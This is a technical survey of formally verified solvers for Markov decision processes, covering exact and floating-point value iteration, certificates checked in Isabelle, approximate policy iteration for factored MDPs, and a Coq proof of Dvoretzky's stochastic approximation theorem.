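| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 19/10 | 19/5 |
| 3 | 1539/500 | 271/50 |
| 4 | 111411/25000 | 3439/500 |
| 5 | 7192899/1250000 | 40951/5000 |

From the third sweep on, the update for A is

$$V_{n+1}(A)=\tfrac{18}{25}V_n(B)+\tfrac{9}{50}V_n(A)$$

and each sweep multiplies the denominator for A by 50. After the 64 sweeps needed for ε = 0.05, this denominator has 107 digits. At γ = 0.99 the same accuracy takes 895 sweeps, and the denominator has about 2,400 digits. Later sweeps are therefore slower than early ones, although they perform the same number of additions and multiplications. The size of these fractions has little to do with the answer itself, since the exact optimal value of A is 720/41.

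Floating-point numbers avoid this growth by keeping a fixed number of binary digits and rounding after each operation. The usual double-precision format takes 64 bits per number. But rounding breaks the refinement condition. In this example, it does so before the first sweep, because 0.9 has no finite binary expansion and the closest double is about $2.2\times10^{-17}$ too large. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz provide a floating-point version for comparison and say that it loses the formal guarantee.

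The loss is mainly one of proof. Suppose rounding changes the result of each sweep by at most $\delta$ in any state. The contraction property shrinks earlier errors by a factor of γ before the next error arrives, so the total error never exceeds

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

In the example, one rounding changes a value by less than $2\times10^{-15}$. Even with ten roundings per state in every sweep, the total error would stay below $2\times10^{-13}$, which is negligible next to ε = 0.05. The Isabelle proof does not include this estimate, and adding it would require formalizing how every operation in the program rounds.

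### Results on planning problems

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tested the solvers on 47 problems from ten domains of the 2018 International Planning Competition. The problems are written in a compact form, so Schäffeler and Abdulaziz first compiled each one into an explicit list of states, actions and transitions. Every solver had four hours and 4 GB of memory per problem. For the infinite-horizon algorithms, the discount factor was 0.95 and the required accuracy was ε = 0.05, except that the verified policy iteration had to find an exact solution. With these settings, even the two-state example would take 144 sweeps of value iteration and end with a 286-digit denominator for A.

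They compared their solvers with PRISM and Storm, two established probabilistic model checkers, after adding discounting to both. PRISM used floating-point arithmetic and Storm used exact arithmetic. The aim was to separate the cost of exact arithmetic from the cost of verified algorithms and data structures. Adding up their results over all ten domains gives the following numbers of solved problems, out of 47:

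| Algorithm | PRISM, floating point | Isabelle, exact | Isabelle, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 35 | 24 | 41 |
| Gauss-Seidel value iteration | 35 | 19 | 41 |
| Modified policy iteration | 35 | 27 | 42 |
| Policy iteration | 35 | 14 | 22 |
| Backward induction, 50 steps, γ = 1 | 42 | 27 | 40 |

Storm solved 29 of the discounted problems exactly.

With exact arithmetic, value iteration solves 17 fewer problems and Gauss-Seidel 22 fewer. The verified data structures don't visibly lower the counts, since three of the four infinite-horizon solvers solve more problems than PRISM when they use floating-point numbers. That doesn't make them better programs in general. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz suspect that PRISM is at a disadvantage partly because its design favours compactly described systems, while these tests used explicit lists. A problem solved in a second also counts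 the same as one solved in three hours.

Large fractions don't fully explain why policy iteration does badly, since switching to floating-point numbers raises its number of solved problems only from 14 to 22. Another reason is that each round solves a linear system by elimination, and the number of arithmetic operations grows with the cube of the number of states. A sweep of value iteration goes through the list of transitions only once. PRISM's policy iteration avoids elimination by approximating the value of each policy, and it solves 35 problems.

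Gauss-Seidel works well with floating-point numbers, but with exact fractions, updating values in place makes the denominators grow even within a single sweep. In the running example, visiting B first gives A the values 36/25, 1872/625 and 69399/15625 after the first three sweeps, all with larger denominators than in ordinary value iteration. The effect is stronger when many states form a chain. Suppose ten states lead to B one after another, each with "go" as its only action. A single sweep that starts at B and works backwards multiplies the denominator by 25 at every state, so the last state ends up with a 14-digit denominator, whereas its value would still be zero after one sweep of ordinary value iteration.

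Modified policy iteration solves more discounted problems than the other algorithms, with either kind of arithmetic. Schäffeler's dissertation nevertheless describes standard value iteration as the most efficient of the verified algorithms in practice. The counts of solved problems do not support this, although value iteration could still be faster on the problems that both algorithms solve.

### Starting from an unverified solution

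To combine speed with a guarantee, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz wrote an unverified Gauss-Seidel solver in Rust that does nearly all the computation in floating-point arithmetic. The verified solver then starts from the resulting values and continues in exact arithmetic, ideally for just one sweep.

This is safe even if the Rust program is incorrect. The verified solver returns a policy only once it finds a guess $V$ for which $d(V,B_*V)$ is below the stopping threshold. The proof that this policy is ε-optimal uses only the contraction property, which holds for all guesses, wherever they came from. The verified solver also computes $B_*V$ itself, in exact arithmetic, so errors in the Rust program cannot affect the test. The solver always terminates because value iteration converges from any starting guess.

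For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the threshold in the example is about 0.00278. Three starting guesses show what happens:

- From (17.56, 20), a sweep gives (17.5608, 20). The change is 0.0008, so the solver stops after one sweep.
- From (10, 20), the first sweep changes A by 6.2. The solver continues and stops after six sweeps.
- From (1000, 1000), it needs 101 sweeps, more than the 64 it needs from zero.

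A bad guess therefore costs time but never produces a wrong answer. A good one passes immediately. If $V$ is within η of $V^*$ in every state, then by the triangle inequality and the contraction property

$$d(V,B_*V)\le d(V,V^*)+d(B_*V^*,B_*V)\le(1+\gamma)\,\eta$$

With the benchmark settings, any guess within 0.00067 of the optimal values passes on the first sweep, and values computed in double precision are normally far closer than that. The fractions also stay short, because a double is exactly an integer divided by a power of two. After one sweep from doubles near 17.56 and 20, the denominator for A has at most 17 digits.

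Exact value iteration solves 40 of the 47 problems when it starts from the Rust program's values, up from 24 without them. The floating-point version, which has no guarantee, solves 41. With the same starting values, exact Gauss-Seidel solves 37 problems instead of 19. It solves three fewer than value iteration because it finishes none of the three problems in the "game-of-life" domain, while value iteration finishes all of them. This is probably because even one exact in-place sweep produces fractions that are too large.

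Modified policy iteration can't use arbitrary guesses in this way, because its proof requires $V\le B_*V$. The guess (17.57, 20) is very close to the optimal values but fails this condition, because a sweep lowers A to about 17.563. To satisfy it, one would first have to subtract a suitable constant from every value.

The same approach can check exact solutions. Given the values (720/41, 20), the verified solver would find that $B_*$ leaves them unchanged, which proves them optimal. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz suggest checking the output of Storm this way. Storm solves many more problems exactly than their own policy iteration does.

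### Floating-point numbers with proved bounds

Kohlen and colleagues keep floating-point arithmetic in the verified program and weaken the refinement condition. The computed number only has to be a lower or upper bound on the real number it stands for, rather than equal to it. Programs can meet this condition on modern processors because the IEEE 754 floating-point standard lets them choose whether to round up or down.

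They apply this to interval iteration, which computes the highest or lowest probability of reaching a target, without discounting. It runs value iteration from a guess that is too low and from one that is too high. In the earlier example, ordinary value iteration could stop at 0.001 when the true probability was 0.5. After one step, interval iteration has bounds of 0.001 and 0.999, so the error is still visibly large. The agent stays where it is with probability 0.998 at each step, so the gap after $n$ steps is $0.998^n$, which falls below $10^{-6}$ after 6,901 steps. Always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up widens the interval slightly but keeps the true probability inside it.

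The refinement proof has to show that each operation preserves bounds. Multiplication can fail to do so when numbers are negative, since −2 is a lower bound for 1 but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. Kohlen and colleagues therefore allow only non-negative numbers. Comparing bounds can also be inconclusive. If an upper bound for $a$ is at most a lower bound for $b$, then $a\le b$, but otherwise either number could be larger. The proof therefore lets the loop stop after any iteration, since the bounds are valid after each one. This guarantees a correct interval but not a narrow one. Kohlen and colleagues prove in Isabelle that the bounds converge in exact arithmetic, once preprocessing has removed most groups of states in which an agent could stay forever. For floating-point numbers, they checked convergence only by experiment.

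On 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states, the verified program was about as fast as two unverified versions in mcsta and narrowed the interval to less than $10^{-6}$ every time. The formal guarantee also extends further than in the Standard ML solvers, because the final theorem is about the program in LLVM, a low-level language used inside many compilers. Isabelle has a formal definition of how LLVM programs behave. The compiler that turns LLVM into machine code remains unverified, as do the parser, the preprocessing in mcsta and a small piece of code that converts probabilities from fractions to doubles. That code first converts the numerator and denominator to doubles and then divides, rounding once up and once down. Doubles cannot represent every integer above $2^{53}$, so the first step could in principle round in the wrong direction.

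Directed rounding should also work for discounted rewards, because the bounds depend only on monotonicity. If $V\le V^*$, then $B_*V\le V^*$, and rounding $B_*V$ down keeps it below $V^*$. Similarly, rounding up preserves upper bounds. With γ < 1, the exact bounds would converge without any preprocessing. Handling negative rewards would require first adding a constant to every reward, which raises the value of every policy by the same amount and so leaves the best policy unchanged. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had already proposed interval arithmetic for their solvers as future work in 2023.

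## Approximate solutions and checked certificates for larger problems

The verified solvers described so far store a value for every state, and each yes-or-no variable added to the system doubles the number of states. Twenty such variables give $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ states. Faster arithmetic shortens each sweep but does not shrink the table of values. One way to handle larger problems is to describe the system compactly and accept an approximate policy. Another is to find the answer with a fast, unverified program and verify only a small program that checks the answer.

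### Factored MDPs and local value functions

A factored MDP describes a state by the values of several variables. Each variable has its own transition probabilities, which depend on only a few of the variables. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified an algorithm for such MDPs that Carlos Guestrin and colleagues published in 2003.

Both papers use a ring of computers as their example. Each machine either works or is broken, and each working machine earns 1 per step. At every step the operator restarts one machine or does nothing. A restarted machine is certain to work at the next step. Any other machine works at the next step with a probability that depends on its own state and on the state of its predecessor in the ring. The probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ is the product of the probabilities for the individual variables:

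$$P(x'\mid x,a)=\prod_i P_i(x'_i\mid x,a)$$

With four machines, an ordinary table for "do nothing" has 16 × 16 = 256 entries. The factored description has four tables of four entries each.

Unfortunately, the value function is usually not compact. A broken machine affects its neighbour after one step and the next machine after two, so the value of a state can depend on all variables at once. Guestrin's algorithm therefore approximates values by a weighted sum of simple basis functions:

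$$V_w(x)=\sum_i w_i\,h_i(x)$$

For the ring, $h_0$ is always 1, and $h_i$ is 1 if machine $i$ works and 0 otherwise. The value function for twenty machines then has 21 weights instead of about a million separate values. But a sum of this form can't express, for example, that two broken neighbours are worse than two broken machines far apart.

The method is fast only if each $h_i$ depends on few variables. The expected value of $h_i$ at the next step then also depends on few variables, which in the ring are just machine $i$ and its predecessor. The action values $Q_w(x,a)$ computed from $V_w$ are therefore also sums of functions of few variables.

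### Approximate policy iteration

The algorithm takes a factored MDP, a set of basis functions, a tolerance ε and a maximum number of rounds. It starts with all weights at zero and a greedy policy for them. In each round it

1. fits new weights $w$ to the current policy π;
2. finds a greedy policy for $V_w$;
3. computes the Bellman error $e=d(V_w,B_*V_w)$.

It stops when $e\le\varepsilon$, when the weights are the same as in the previous round, or when it runs out of rounds.

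The fitting step solves a linear program, which is the problem of minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here the program minimizes a number φ subject to

$$|Q_w(x,\pi(x))-V_w(x)|\le\varphi\quad\text{for every state }x$$

so it looks for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying the Bellman equation for π.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, a single basis function that is always 1 gives both states the same value $w$. (A factored MDP offers the same actions in every state, so B now has both "stay" and "go", with identical effects.) The greedy policy for $w=0$ is "always stay". Under it, $Q_w-V_w$ is $1-0.1w$ in A and $2-0.1w$ in B. The larger of the two absolute values is smallest at $w=15$, where φ = 0.5. With both values at 15, "stay" still looks better than "go" in A, so the policy does not change. The next round returns the same weight, and the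 algorithm stops with "always stay", which is the wrong policy for this γ. Adding a second basis function that is 1 only in B would let the weights represent every value function, and the algorithm would become exact policy iteration.

In their text, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz describe the fitted $V_w$ as the best possible estimate of the policy's value, but their Isabelle definition and the linear program minimize the gap in the Bellman equation, which can give a very different answer. For the policy "always go", whose values are 17.56 and 20, the closest constant is about 18.78, but the linear program returns 10.

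### Avoiding the list of states

A policy for a million states also needs a compact form, so the algorithm represents it as a decision list. Each entry pairs a condition on a few variables with an action, and the agent takes the action of the first entry whose condition holds. To build the list, the algorithm computes how much better each action is than a default action, here "do nothing". It keeps the cases in which the difference is positive, sorts them from largest to smallest and puts the default at the end. If restarting carries no penalty, the advantage of restarting machine $i$ depends only on that machine and its predecessor. Each machine then contributes at most four entries, so a ring of twenty machines needs at most 81, including the default.

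Computing the Bellman error means maximizing, over all states, a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables. Variable elimination does this one variable at a time. For example, to maximize $f(x_1,x_2)+g(x_2,x_3)$, it first computes $m(x_2)=\max_{x_3}g(x_2,x_3)$ and then maximizes $f(x_1,x_2)+m(x_2)$. For a chain of twenty yes-or-no variables with one function for each pair of neighbours, this takes 76 function evaluations. The savings depend on the order of elimination and disappear if the intermediate functions involve too many variables.

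The same idea shrinks the linear program. The direct version has two constraints per state. The compact version adds a variable for each value of $m$, with constraints such as $m(x_2)\ge g(x_2,x_3)$. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that both versions allow exactly the same weights and values of φ.

They had to change the published algorithm in three places:

- The original definition of the variables that matter for an action's advantage left out those that affect only the default action. In the ring, a restart succeeds whatever the state, so the machine and its predecessor matter only through what would happen without the restart. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz assume the omission was an oversight.
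- Each decision-list entry applies only to states that no earlier entry covers. The original excluded the other states with equations that could set a variable to −∞, which the linear-programming solvers don't accept. The verified version leaves these equations out, with a proof that the solutions stay the same.
- The algorithm generates constraints separately for each entry and then combines them. If two entries used the same name for an auxiliary variable, their constraints would interfere. The verified version labels every auxiliary variable with the entry it belongs to, a point that the original paper does not discuss.

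### The error bound

Let π be the final policy and $e$ the final Bellman error. The Isabelle theorem gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,d(V^\pi,V^*)\le 2\gamma e$$

In the example $e=0.5$, so "always stay" is at most 9 below the optimum, close to the actual gap of 7.56. The bound in the main text of the paper has the fitted values $V_w$ in place of $V^\pi$. That version fails at γ = 0, where it would force $V_w=V^*$, but in the example the fitted constant would be 1.5 and the optimal values 1 and 2.

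The theorem applies to runs that end because the weights have converged, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. Exact policy iteration finishes because no new policy is worse than the previous one. With approximation, a new policy can be worse. If the algorithm started from "always go" in the example, it would fit a value of 10 to both states and switch to "always stay". The usual argument therefore no longer rules out a return to an earlier policy, and only the limit on rounds guarantees that the run ends. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small $e$, which depends on the basis functions.

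This inequality does not seem to require convergence. The earlier argument for modified policy iteration shows that a greedy policy for any guess $V$ is within $2\gamma\,d(V,B_*V)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal. The algorithm returns a greedy policy for $V_w$ and the exact Bellman error of $V_w$, so the bound also holds when it runs out of rounds.

### Results on the ring

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz exported the verified algorithm as a program in the language Scala and ran it on rings of 1 to 20 machines with γ = 0.9. Whenever it finished, the weights had converged after five rounds. Constraint counts are for the last round:

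| Machines | States | Constraints | Total time (s) | Time in the linear-programming solver (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 74 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,378 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,578 | 8.89 | 2.45 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 48,778 | 34.69 | 8.67 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 79,978 | 92.19 | 30.25 |

The compact linear program is larger than the direct one for small rings and becomes smaller from 15 machines on. At 19 machines, the direct version would have 1,048,576 constraints. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz report no times for the rings of 18 and 20 machines, explaining that the solver, SoPlex, could not find an exact rational solution on larger systems.

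Schäffeler's dissertation presents the factored solver as scaling to larger systems than the table-based solvers, which it describes as handling up to hundreds of thousands of states. Half a million states is a modest increase over that. The slow growth of the running time is better evidence for the method, although it comes from a single, very regular problem. The published results also omit the Bellman errors, so they don't show how good the policies were.

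### Certificates for linear programs

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz check the answers of SoPlex, an unverified solver. The solver must supply a certificate with its answer, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to check. A small program, verified in Isabelle, then accepts or rejects the answer. Errors in the solver can cause a rejection, but they can't make the checker accept a wrong answer.

For "always stay" with one basis function, the linear program has two variables, $w$ and φ. It minimizes φ subject to

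$$\begin{aligned}\varphi+0.1w&\ge 2, &\qquad \varphi-0.1w&\ge-2,\\ \varphi+0.1w&\ge 1, &\qquad \varphi-0.1w&\ge-1\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the solver returns $w=15$ and φ = 1/2. The checker can substitute these numbers and confirm that all four constraints hold, but this doesn't exclude a better solution. As a certificate, the solver therefore supplies a non-negative multiplier for each constraint. Here the multipliers are 1/2 for the top-left constraint, 1/2 for the bottom-right one and 0 for the others. Multiplying and adding gives

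$$\tfrac12(\varphi+0.1w)+\tfrac12(\varphi-0.1w)\ge\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)$$

The left-hand side is φ and the right-hand side is 1/2, so no solution can have φ below 1/2, and the proposed solution is optimal.

The multipliers are a solution to a related problem, the dual linear program. Strong duality, a classical theorem, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has an optimal solution, so a correct solver can always supply them. Multipliers can also show that a linear program has no solution, by combining its constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

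The checker needs exact numbers. If the solver rounded $w$ to 14.999999 and kept φ = 1/2, the top-left constraint would fail by 0.0000001 and the checker would reject the solution. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore use the exact mode of SoPlex, which also limited the size of the rings. They suggest using faster floating-point solvers in future, with a certified bound on the solver's error that would be included in the analysis of the algorithm.

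The bound on the final policy would hold even without certified optimality of the weights, because the verified program computes the greedy policy and the Bellman error itself, and the argument above works for any weights. Poorly fitted weights would only make $e$ larger, much as a bad starting guess from the unverified Rust solver slows the computation without affecting correctness. Certified optimality matters for the separate claim that the weights are the best fit.

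### Fixed-point certificates for reachability

Certificates can also cover undiscounted problems, such as finding the highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a target. The Bellman operators for these problems are not contractions, so *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates that depend on monotonicity instead.

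Let $F$ be the operator that assigns 1 to target states and, to every other state, the highest or lowest expected value over the next actions, depending on the question. The true probabilities are the smallest fixed point of $F$, but they may not be the only one. For example, the function that is 1 everywhere is always a fixed point.

The checker tests an upper bound $x$ by checking that $F(x)\le x$ in every state. The functions from states to [0, 1] form a complete lattice and $F$ is monotone, so by the Knaster-Tarski theorem the least fixed point of $F$ is the greatest lower bound of all $x$ with $F(x)\le x$. Any $x$ that passes the test is therefore at least as large as this fixed point, which gives the true probabilities.

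Consider again the state that leads to a goal with probability 0.001, to a dead end with probability 0.001 and otherwise back to itself. A solver claims that the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.5. The checker computes

$$0.001\times1+0.001\times0+0.998\times0.5=0.5$$

and accepts. If the solver had claimed 0.4, the result would have been 0.4002, and the checker would have rejected it. Interval iteration needs thousands of steps to find this probability, but checking the answer takes only one application of $F$ for each bound.

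Lower bounds are harder, because $x\le F(x)$ is not enough. A solver could wrongly output probability 1 for reaching a target from the dead end. The dead end only leads to itself, so the inequality would hold there as $1\le 1$. The certificate must also give each state a rank, which is a whole number or infinity. Target states may have rank 0. For bounds on the lowest probability, any other state with a finite rank must have, under every action, a possible next state of smaller rank. Every non-target state with $x>0$ needs a finite rank. The dead end can't have one, since its only successor is itself, so the checker rejects the certificate.

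We can see why these conditions are enough by treating the target states as final. From a state with a finite rank, a run always has some chance of moving down through the ranks to the target, whatever the agent does. Because there are finitely many states, this chance has a positive minimum, so with probability 1 a run either reaches the target or eventually visits only states with $x=0$. Because $x\le F(x)$, the expected value of $x$ never falls along the run. In the limit this expected value is at most the probability of having reached the target, so the initial $x$ is a valid lower bound.

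For the highest probability, one good policy is enough, so only one action in each state needs to be able to reach a smaller rank. That action must also keep the expected value of $x$ from falling. In the running example, suppose the target is B and a solver returns 1 as the probability of reaching it from A. "Stay" satisfies $x\le F(x)$ but never reaches B. "Go" also satisfies it and can lead to B, so A can have rank 1 and the certificate is valid.

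Bounds on the expected reward collected on the way to a target need similar evidence. Chatterjee and colleagues mainly treat a run that never reaches the target as having infinite reward. An upper bound again has to satisfy $F(x)\le x$, where $F$ now includes rewards, and every state with a finite bound needs a finite rank. A lower bound has to satisfy $x\le F(x)$, but $x=\infty$ would satisfy this even where the true value is finite. For each state with an infinite lower bound, the certificate must therefore show, with a different kind of rank, that a run from that state can miss the target.

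### The cost of certificates

Chatterjee and colleagues extended the model checker Storm to produce these certificates, proved in Isabelle that a valid certificate implies the bounds, and generated a verified checker that uses exact fractions. Hölzl had earlier verified a similar checker, but it covered only upper bounds on the highest probabilities and lower bounds on the lowest. According to Schäffeler, Hölzl's work also didn't explain how to generate certificates or test the checker on benchmarks.

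Exact solutions satisfy the inequalities automatically, while floating-point solutions often fail them by a tiny amount. Directed rounding helps. So does smoothing, in which each new value is a mixture of the old value and the result of the usual update. Using either exact policy iteration or interval iteration with both corrections, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark instances. (The numbers in the paper's description of the benchmark set add up to 437.)

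Generating a certificate typically took at most twice as long as ordinary model checking for exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. For exact policy iteration, running the verified checker as well roughly doubled the total time and caused some additional instances to run out of time or memory. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, and reading the input file was a major bottleneck. During development, rejected certificates also helped Chatterjee and colleagues find bugs in their additions to Storm.

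### Verified interval iteration

Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver itself, as described in the previous section. Because $F$ is monotone and the program rounds in the safe direction, valid bounds remain valid after every step, and the result needs no certificate.

Valid bounds may still never meet. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or gamble, reaching the goal or a dead end with probability 1/2 each. The highest probability of reaching the goal is 1/2, but an upper bound that starts at 1 remains there, because staying keeps the current bound. Preprocessing removes such loops. For the lowest probability, it instead merges the state with the dead end, because an agent that stays forever never reaches the goal.

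The convergence proof sorts the states of the preprocessed MDP into levels. The goal and the dead end form level 0. A state belongs to the next level if every action gives it some chance of moving to a lower one. Let $L$ be the highest level and η the smallest transition probability. Whatever the agent does, it reaches the goal or the dead end within $L$ steps with probability at least $\eta^L$. After $nL$ steps the gap between the bounds is therefore at most

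$$(1-\eta^L)^n$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.001, $L=1$ and the formula guarantees a gap of $10^{-6}$ after 13,809 steps, twice as many as the example needs. With 20 levels and η = 0.1, it would guarantee the same gap only after about $3\times10^{22}$ steps. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting running times.

In the experiments, the verified program needed the same number of iterations as the standard unverified version on all models except one that was designed to converge slowly. It used about 20% more memory. These comparisons cover only the iteration, since mcsta builds and preprocesses the model the same way for all versions.

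Kohlen and colleagues also considered certifying the results instead. A checker could apply $F$ again and test whether the bounds move in the right direction, but it would also need evidence that preprocessing removed all the loops. The ranks of Chatterjee and colleagues provide comparable evidence for any finite MDP, so a preprocessing error can't make the checker accept a false bound. The verified program relies on mcsta's unverified preprocessing, but it handled larger models, since certificate generation in Storm usually timed out above ten million states.

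## Stochastic approximation and Dvoretzky's theorem

All the programs described so far take the transition probabilities as input, but a learner doesn't have them. To update "go" in A, value iteration computes the average $0.9\,(0.8\,V(B)+0.2\,V(A))$. A learner that tries "go" once gets either $0.9\,V(B)$ or $0.9\,V(A)$, depending on where it lands. Each sample is the Bellman update plus an error that averages to zero. Banach's theorem applies only to exact updates, so it doesn't show that updates with such errors converge. Stochastic approximation gives conditions under which they do.

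### Why step sizes must shrink, but not too fast

Suppose for now that the learner already knows that A is worth 17.56 and B is worth 20, and only wants to estimate the value of "go". Each attempt gives a reading $y_n$, which is 18 with probability 0.8 and 15.80 with probability 0.2. The mean reading is 17.56. After each attempt, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the new reading:

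$$x_n=x_{n-1}+\alpha_n\,(y_n-x_{n-1})$$

With step sizes $\alpha_n=1/n$, the estimate $x_n$ is the average of the first $n$ readings. For example, the readings 18, 15.80 and 18 give the estimates 18, 16.90 and 17.27. By the law of large numbers, the estimates converge to 17.56 with probability 1.

Step sizes of $1/n^2$ shrink too fast. The first step has size 1, so the first estimate is the first reading. Step $n$ then multiplies the weight of that reading by $1-1/n^2$, and

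$$\prod_{n=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac1{n^2}\Big)=\frac12$$

Half of the final estimate therefore comes from the first reading. If the first attempt fails, the estimate can never end above $\tfrac12\times15.80+\tfrac12\times18=16.90$, even if every later attempt succeeds. On average it then ends at 16.68, which is below the 16.80 that "stay" is worth, so the learner could settle on the wrong action. For step sizes below 1, old information loses all its weight in the limit exactly when the step sizes add up to infinity, but the numbers $1/n^2$ add up to only about 1.64.

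Step sizes that don't shrink cause a different problem. With $\alpha_n=0.1$ throughout, the learner soon forgets its early readings, but each new one keeps moving the estimate, which fluctuates around 17.56 forever with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The noise in reading $n$ enters the estimate multiplied by $\alpha_n$, so its variance is multiplied by $\alpha_n^2$. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the total variance that enters is finite, and the noise eventually stops mattering. The Robbins-Monro condition combines both requirements:

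$$\sum_n\alpha_n=\infty,\qquad\sum_n\alpha_n^2<\infty$$

The condition on the squares is sufficient but not always necessary. Step sizes of $1/\sqrt n$ violate it, yet the estimate of "go" would still converge. Vajjha and colleagues note that convergence can be faster in practice when step sizes shrink slowly.

### From Robbins and Monro to Dvoretzky

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the general scheme in 1951. Imagine a machine with a dial. At setting $x$ it produces noisy readings with mean $M(x)$, and someone who doesn't know $M$ wants the setting at which the mean is $b$. Robbins and Monro's rule is

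$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\alpha_n\,(b-y_n)$$

where $y_n$ is a reading taken at setting $x_n$. A reading below $b$ turns the dial up, and a reading above $b$ turns it down. Averaging is a special case: if the "reading" is the current estimate minus a fresh observation, and $b=0$, the rule becomes the one in the previous subsection.

According to Vajjha and colleagues, Robbins and Monro assumed that the readings are bounded, that $M$ never decreases, and that it has a positive slope at the solution. They proved that the expected squared error goes to zero. This makes a large error at any particular late time unlikely, but doesn't rule out runs in which large errors keep recurring, ever more rarely. In 1954 Julius Blum proved convergence with probability 1, so such runs have probability zero. He also assumed bounded variance instead of bounded readings and let $M(x)$ grow as fast as a linear function.

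Aryeh Dvoretzky's theorem of 1956 covers these schemes and many others. It concerns any process of the form

$$X_{n+1}=T_n(X_1,\dots,X_n)+W_n$$

where $T_n$ gives the next estimate without noise and $W_n$ is the noise. Stating it precisely requires a filtration, a growing sequence $\mathcal F_1\subseteq\mathcal F_2\subseteq\dots$ of collections of events. $\mathcal F_n$ contains the events that an observer can decide by step $n$. The usual Greek letters in the theorem would clash with the step size and the discount factor, so $\tau_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ replace them here. The hypotheses are:

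- The estimates $X_n$ are real-valued random variables on a probability space, and $\mathcal F_n$ determines $X_n$.
- Each $T_n$ is a measurable function, which means that probabilities of events about its result make sense.
- $\mathcal F_{n+1}$ determines the noise $W_n$, whose mean given the past is zero: $\mathbb E[W_n\mid\mathcal F_n]=0$.
- The total variance of the noise is finite: $\sum_n\mathbb E[W_n^2]<\infty$.
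- There are non-negative numbers $\tau_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ with $\tau_n\to0$, $\sum_nb_n<\infty$ and $\sum_nc_n=\infty$.
- There is a target $x^*$ such that, for every $n$ and all possible past estimates,

$$|T_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)-x^*|\le\max\big(\tau_n,\;(1+b_n)\,|x_n-x^*|-c_n\big)$$

The conclusion is that $X_n$ converges to $x^*$ with probability 1.

The last inequality constrains the noiseless step. Far from the target, the step must reduce the error by at least $c_n$, and these reductions sum to infinity, so they can make up for any initial error. The factor $1+b_n$ allows small increases whose total effect is limited. Within $\tau_n$ of the target, the step only has to stay within $\tau_n$.

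To apply the theorem to averaging, let μ be the mean reading. The noiseless step multiplies the error by $1-\alpha_n$, whereas the theorem's bound subtracts from it. Let $\rho_n$ be positive numbers that go to zero. If the error is larger than $\rho_n$, multiplying it by $1-\alpha_n$ reduces it by at least $\alpha_n\rho_n$. Otherwise it stays within $\rho_n$. So $\tau_n=\rho_n$, $b_n=0$ and $c_n=\alpha_n\rho_n$ satisfy the theorem's conditions if $\sum\alpha_n\rho_n=\infty$. For $\alpha_n=1/n$, the choice $\rho_n=1/\log(n+1)$ works. In general, $\rho_n=1/(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n)$ works, by a result of Niels Henrik Abel from 1828.

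Robbins and Monro's scheme satisfies the hypotheses for similar reasons, even under Blum's weaker assumptions. Vajjha and colleagues show this in their text but don't list it among the results they formalized. They also say that the theorem implies the convergence of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz's 1952 method for finding the maximum of an unknown function, and of various forms of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The Coq theorem is about a single real number, so it directly covers gradient descent only when there is one parameter. Versions for vectors and infinite-dimensional spaces have pen-and-paper proofs.

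### The proof in Coq

Vajjha and colleagues formalized a short proof that Cyrus Derman and Jerome Sacks published in 1959. With the target moved to zero, it goes as follows:

1. Increase the numbers $\tau_n$ so that they still go to zero but $\sum_n\mathbb E[W_n^2]/\tau_n^2$ is finite. A theorem of Paul du Bois-Reymond makes this possible. For every convergent series of non-negative terms, one can multiply the terms by factors that grow to infinity without making the sum infinite. For the terms $1/n^2$, for example, the factors $\sqrt n$ work.
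2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that $|W_n|\ge\tau_n$ is at most $\mathbb E[W_n^2]/\tau_n^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum. The Borel-Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, $|W_n|\ge\tau_n$ happens only finitely often.
3. Let $Z_n=W_n\,\mathrm{sgn}(T_n)$, which is positive when the noise pushes the estimate away from zero. The sign of $T_n$ is already known at step $n$, so the mean of $Z_n$ given the past is still zero. A theorem in Michel Loève's work then shows that $\sum_nZ_n$ converges with probability 1.
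4. Take $n$ large enough that $|W_n|<\tau_n$. If $|T_n|\le\tau_n$, then $|X_{n+1}|\le2\tau_n$. Otherwise the noise is too small to change the sign, so $|X_{n+1}|=|T_n|+Z_n$. In both cases,

$$|X_{n+1}|\le\max\big(2\tau_n,\;(1+b_n)|X_n|+Z_n-c_n\big)$$

5. A lemma about ordinary sequences of real numbers shows that any sequence with this property goes to zero.

The last step is deterministic and applies to each run separately, outside a set of runs with probability zero. If every $b_n$ is zero, then while the error stays above $2\tau_n$, each step adds at most $Z_n-c_n$ to it. The $c_n$ add up to infinity and the sum of the $Z_n$ converges, so the error eventually falls to $2\tau_n$ or below. After that, it can rise only by a sum of later $Z_n$, and such sums become arbitrarily small. If the $b_n$ are not all zero, the result still holds because the factors $1+b_n$ have a finite product.

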